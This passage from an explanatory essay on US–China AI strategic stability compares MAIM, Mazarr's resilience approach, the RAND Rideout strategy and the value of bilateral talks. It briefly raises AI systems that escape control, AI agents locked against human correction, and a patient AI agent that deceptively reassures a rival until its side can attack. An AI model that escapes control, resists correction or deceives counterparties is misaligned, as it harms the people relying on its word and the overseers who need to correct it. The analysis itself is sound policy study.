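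An AI agent could help most with the type shift problem if its instructions were locked. If A gave its agent lasting authority and a permanent instruction to respect B's survival, an election would not change the agent's aims. The lock, not the agent's patience, would make A's promise more believable. If A could rewrite the instructions, a patient agent would offer B little comfort, because it could keep the promise for decades while A prepared to break it. Patell and Guest warn that permanent instructions are also dangerous, since people may need to correct an AI system that goes wrong, and the same technique could lock in bad principles.

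Less ambitious measures would use existing institutions. The American government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, report more openly to Congress on secret weapons programmes and give Congress a stronger role in decisions to use force. Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an attack by automated systems that ended in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready. Patell and Guest do not expect any one measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

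### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr agrees with much of the case for restraint but relies less on promises. His alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for these commitments to work alone. He would add better intelligence on AI progress, continued investment to avoid falling far behind and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. Such a society would disperse, harden and sometimes conceal its data centres, and its essential services could keep running after a serious cyberattack.

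Mazarr is less worried than Hendrycks and colleagues about a sudden leap to dominance. He expects a long series of smaller emergencies caused by terrorists, criminals or AI systems that escape control. Attacks on a rival's data centres would do little about most of these emergencies, while resilience would help with all of them.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces. The proposal draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Its aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

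In Fearon's condition, resilience mainly raises A's present strength against an attack, so B has less to gain by striking before the power shift. Unlike a promise, hardened data centres and backup systems work whatever A intends, and B can see that an attack would fail without trusting anyone. B could also help by preparing to counter A's future weapons, which would lower A's later chance of winning.

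Resilience conflicts with MAIM. The threat of sabotage works only while projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Mazarr's proposal and the Rideout strategy would remove that vulnerability. If A began to fortify its sites while B still relied on MAIM, B might fear losing its last chance to sabotage them and attack before the work was finished.

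Resilience can also make promises of restraint harder to verify. To believe A's guarantees, B would need to know where A's large data centres are and what they run, but Mazarr's plan includes hiding some of them. A government could reduce this problem by building spare capacity and protecting known sites instead of concealing them, though this would cost more.

A patient government would invest more in resilience, since most of the benefit comes years later and voters see little of it before an emergency. State B's short horizon could therefore leave it poorly protected as well as behind in AI, and the poor protection would give it more reason to fear A's growing strength.

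### What talks could add

The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve several of these proposals. Under MAIM, the two governments could explain which projects they would not tolerate. Under Mazarr's plan, they could each promise not to attack the other's AI programmes, and they could cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Fearon also sees a possible common interest in preventing this, though he expects controls to be difficult because biotechnology has many peaceful uses.

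Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, since a government gives up almost nothing by offering them. They still think regular meetings would have some value. Officials could learn whether the other side found their promises credible before it considered an attack, and repeated contact would give some evidence about whether intentions had changed.

That evidence would be weaker if patient AI agents ran the talks. A human government that has kept its word through several changes of leader has given some evidence of its lasting aims. But an AI agent instructed to reassure B until A was strong enough to attack would behave just as well over the same period. B would learn more from an agreement to place chips in escrow, or from inspectors' access to A's data centres, than from any number of friendly meetings.
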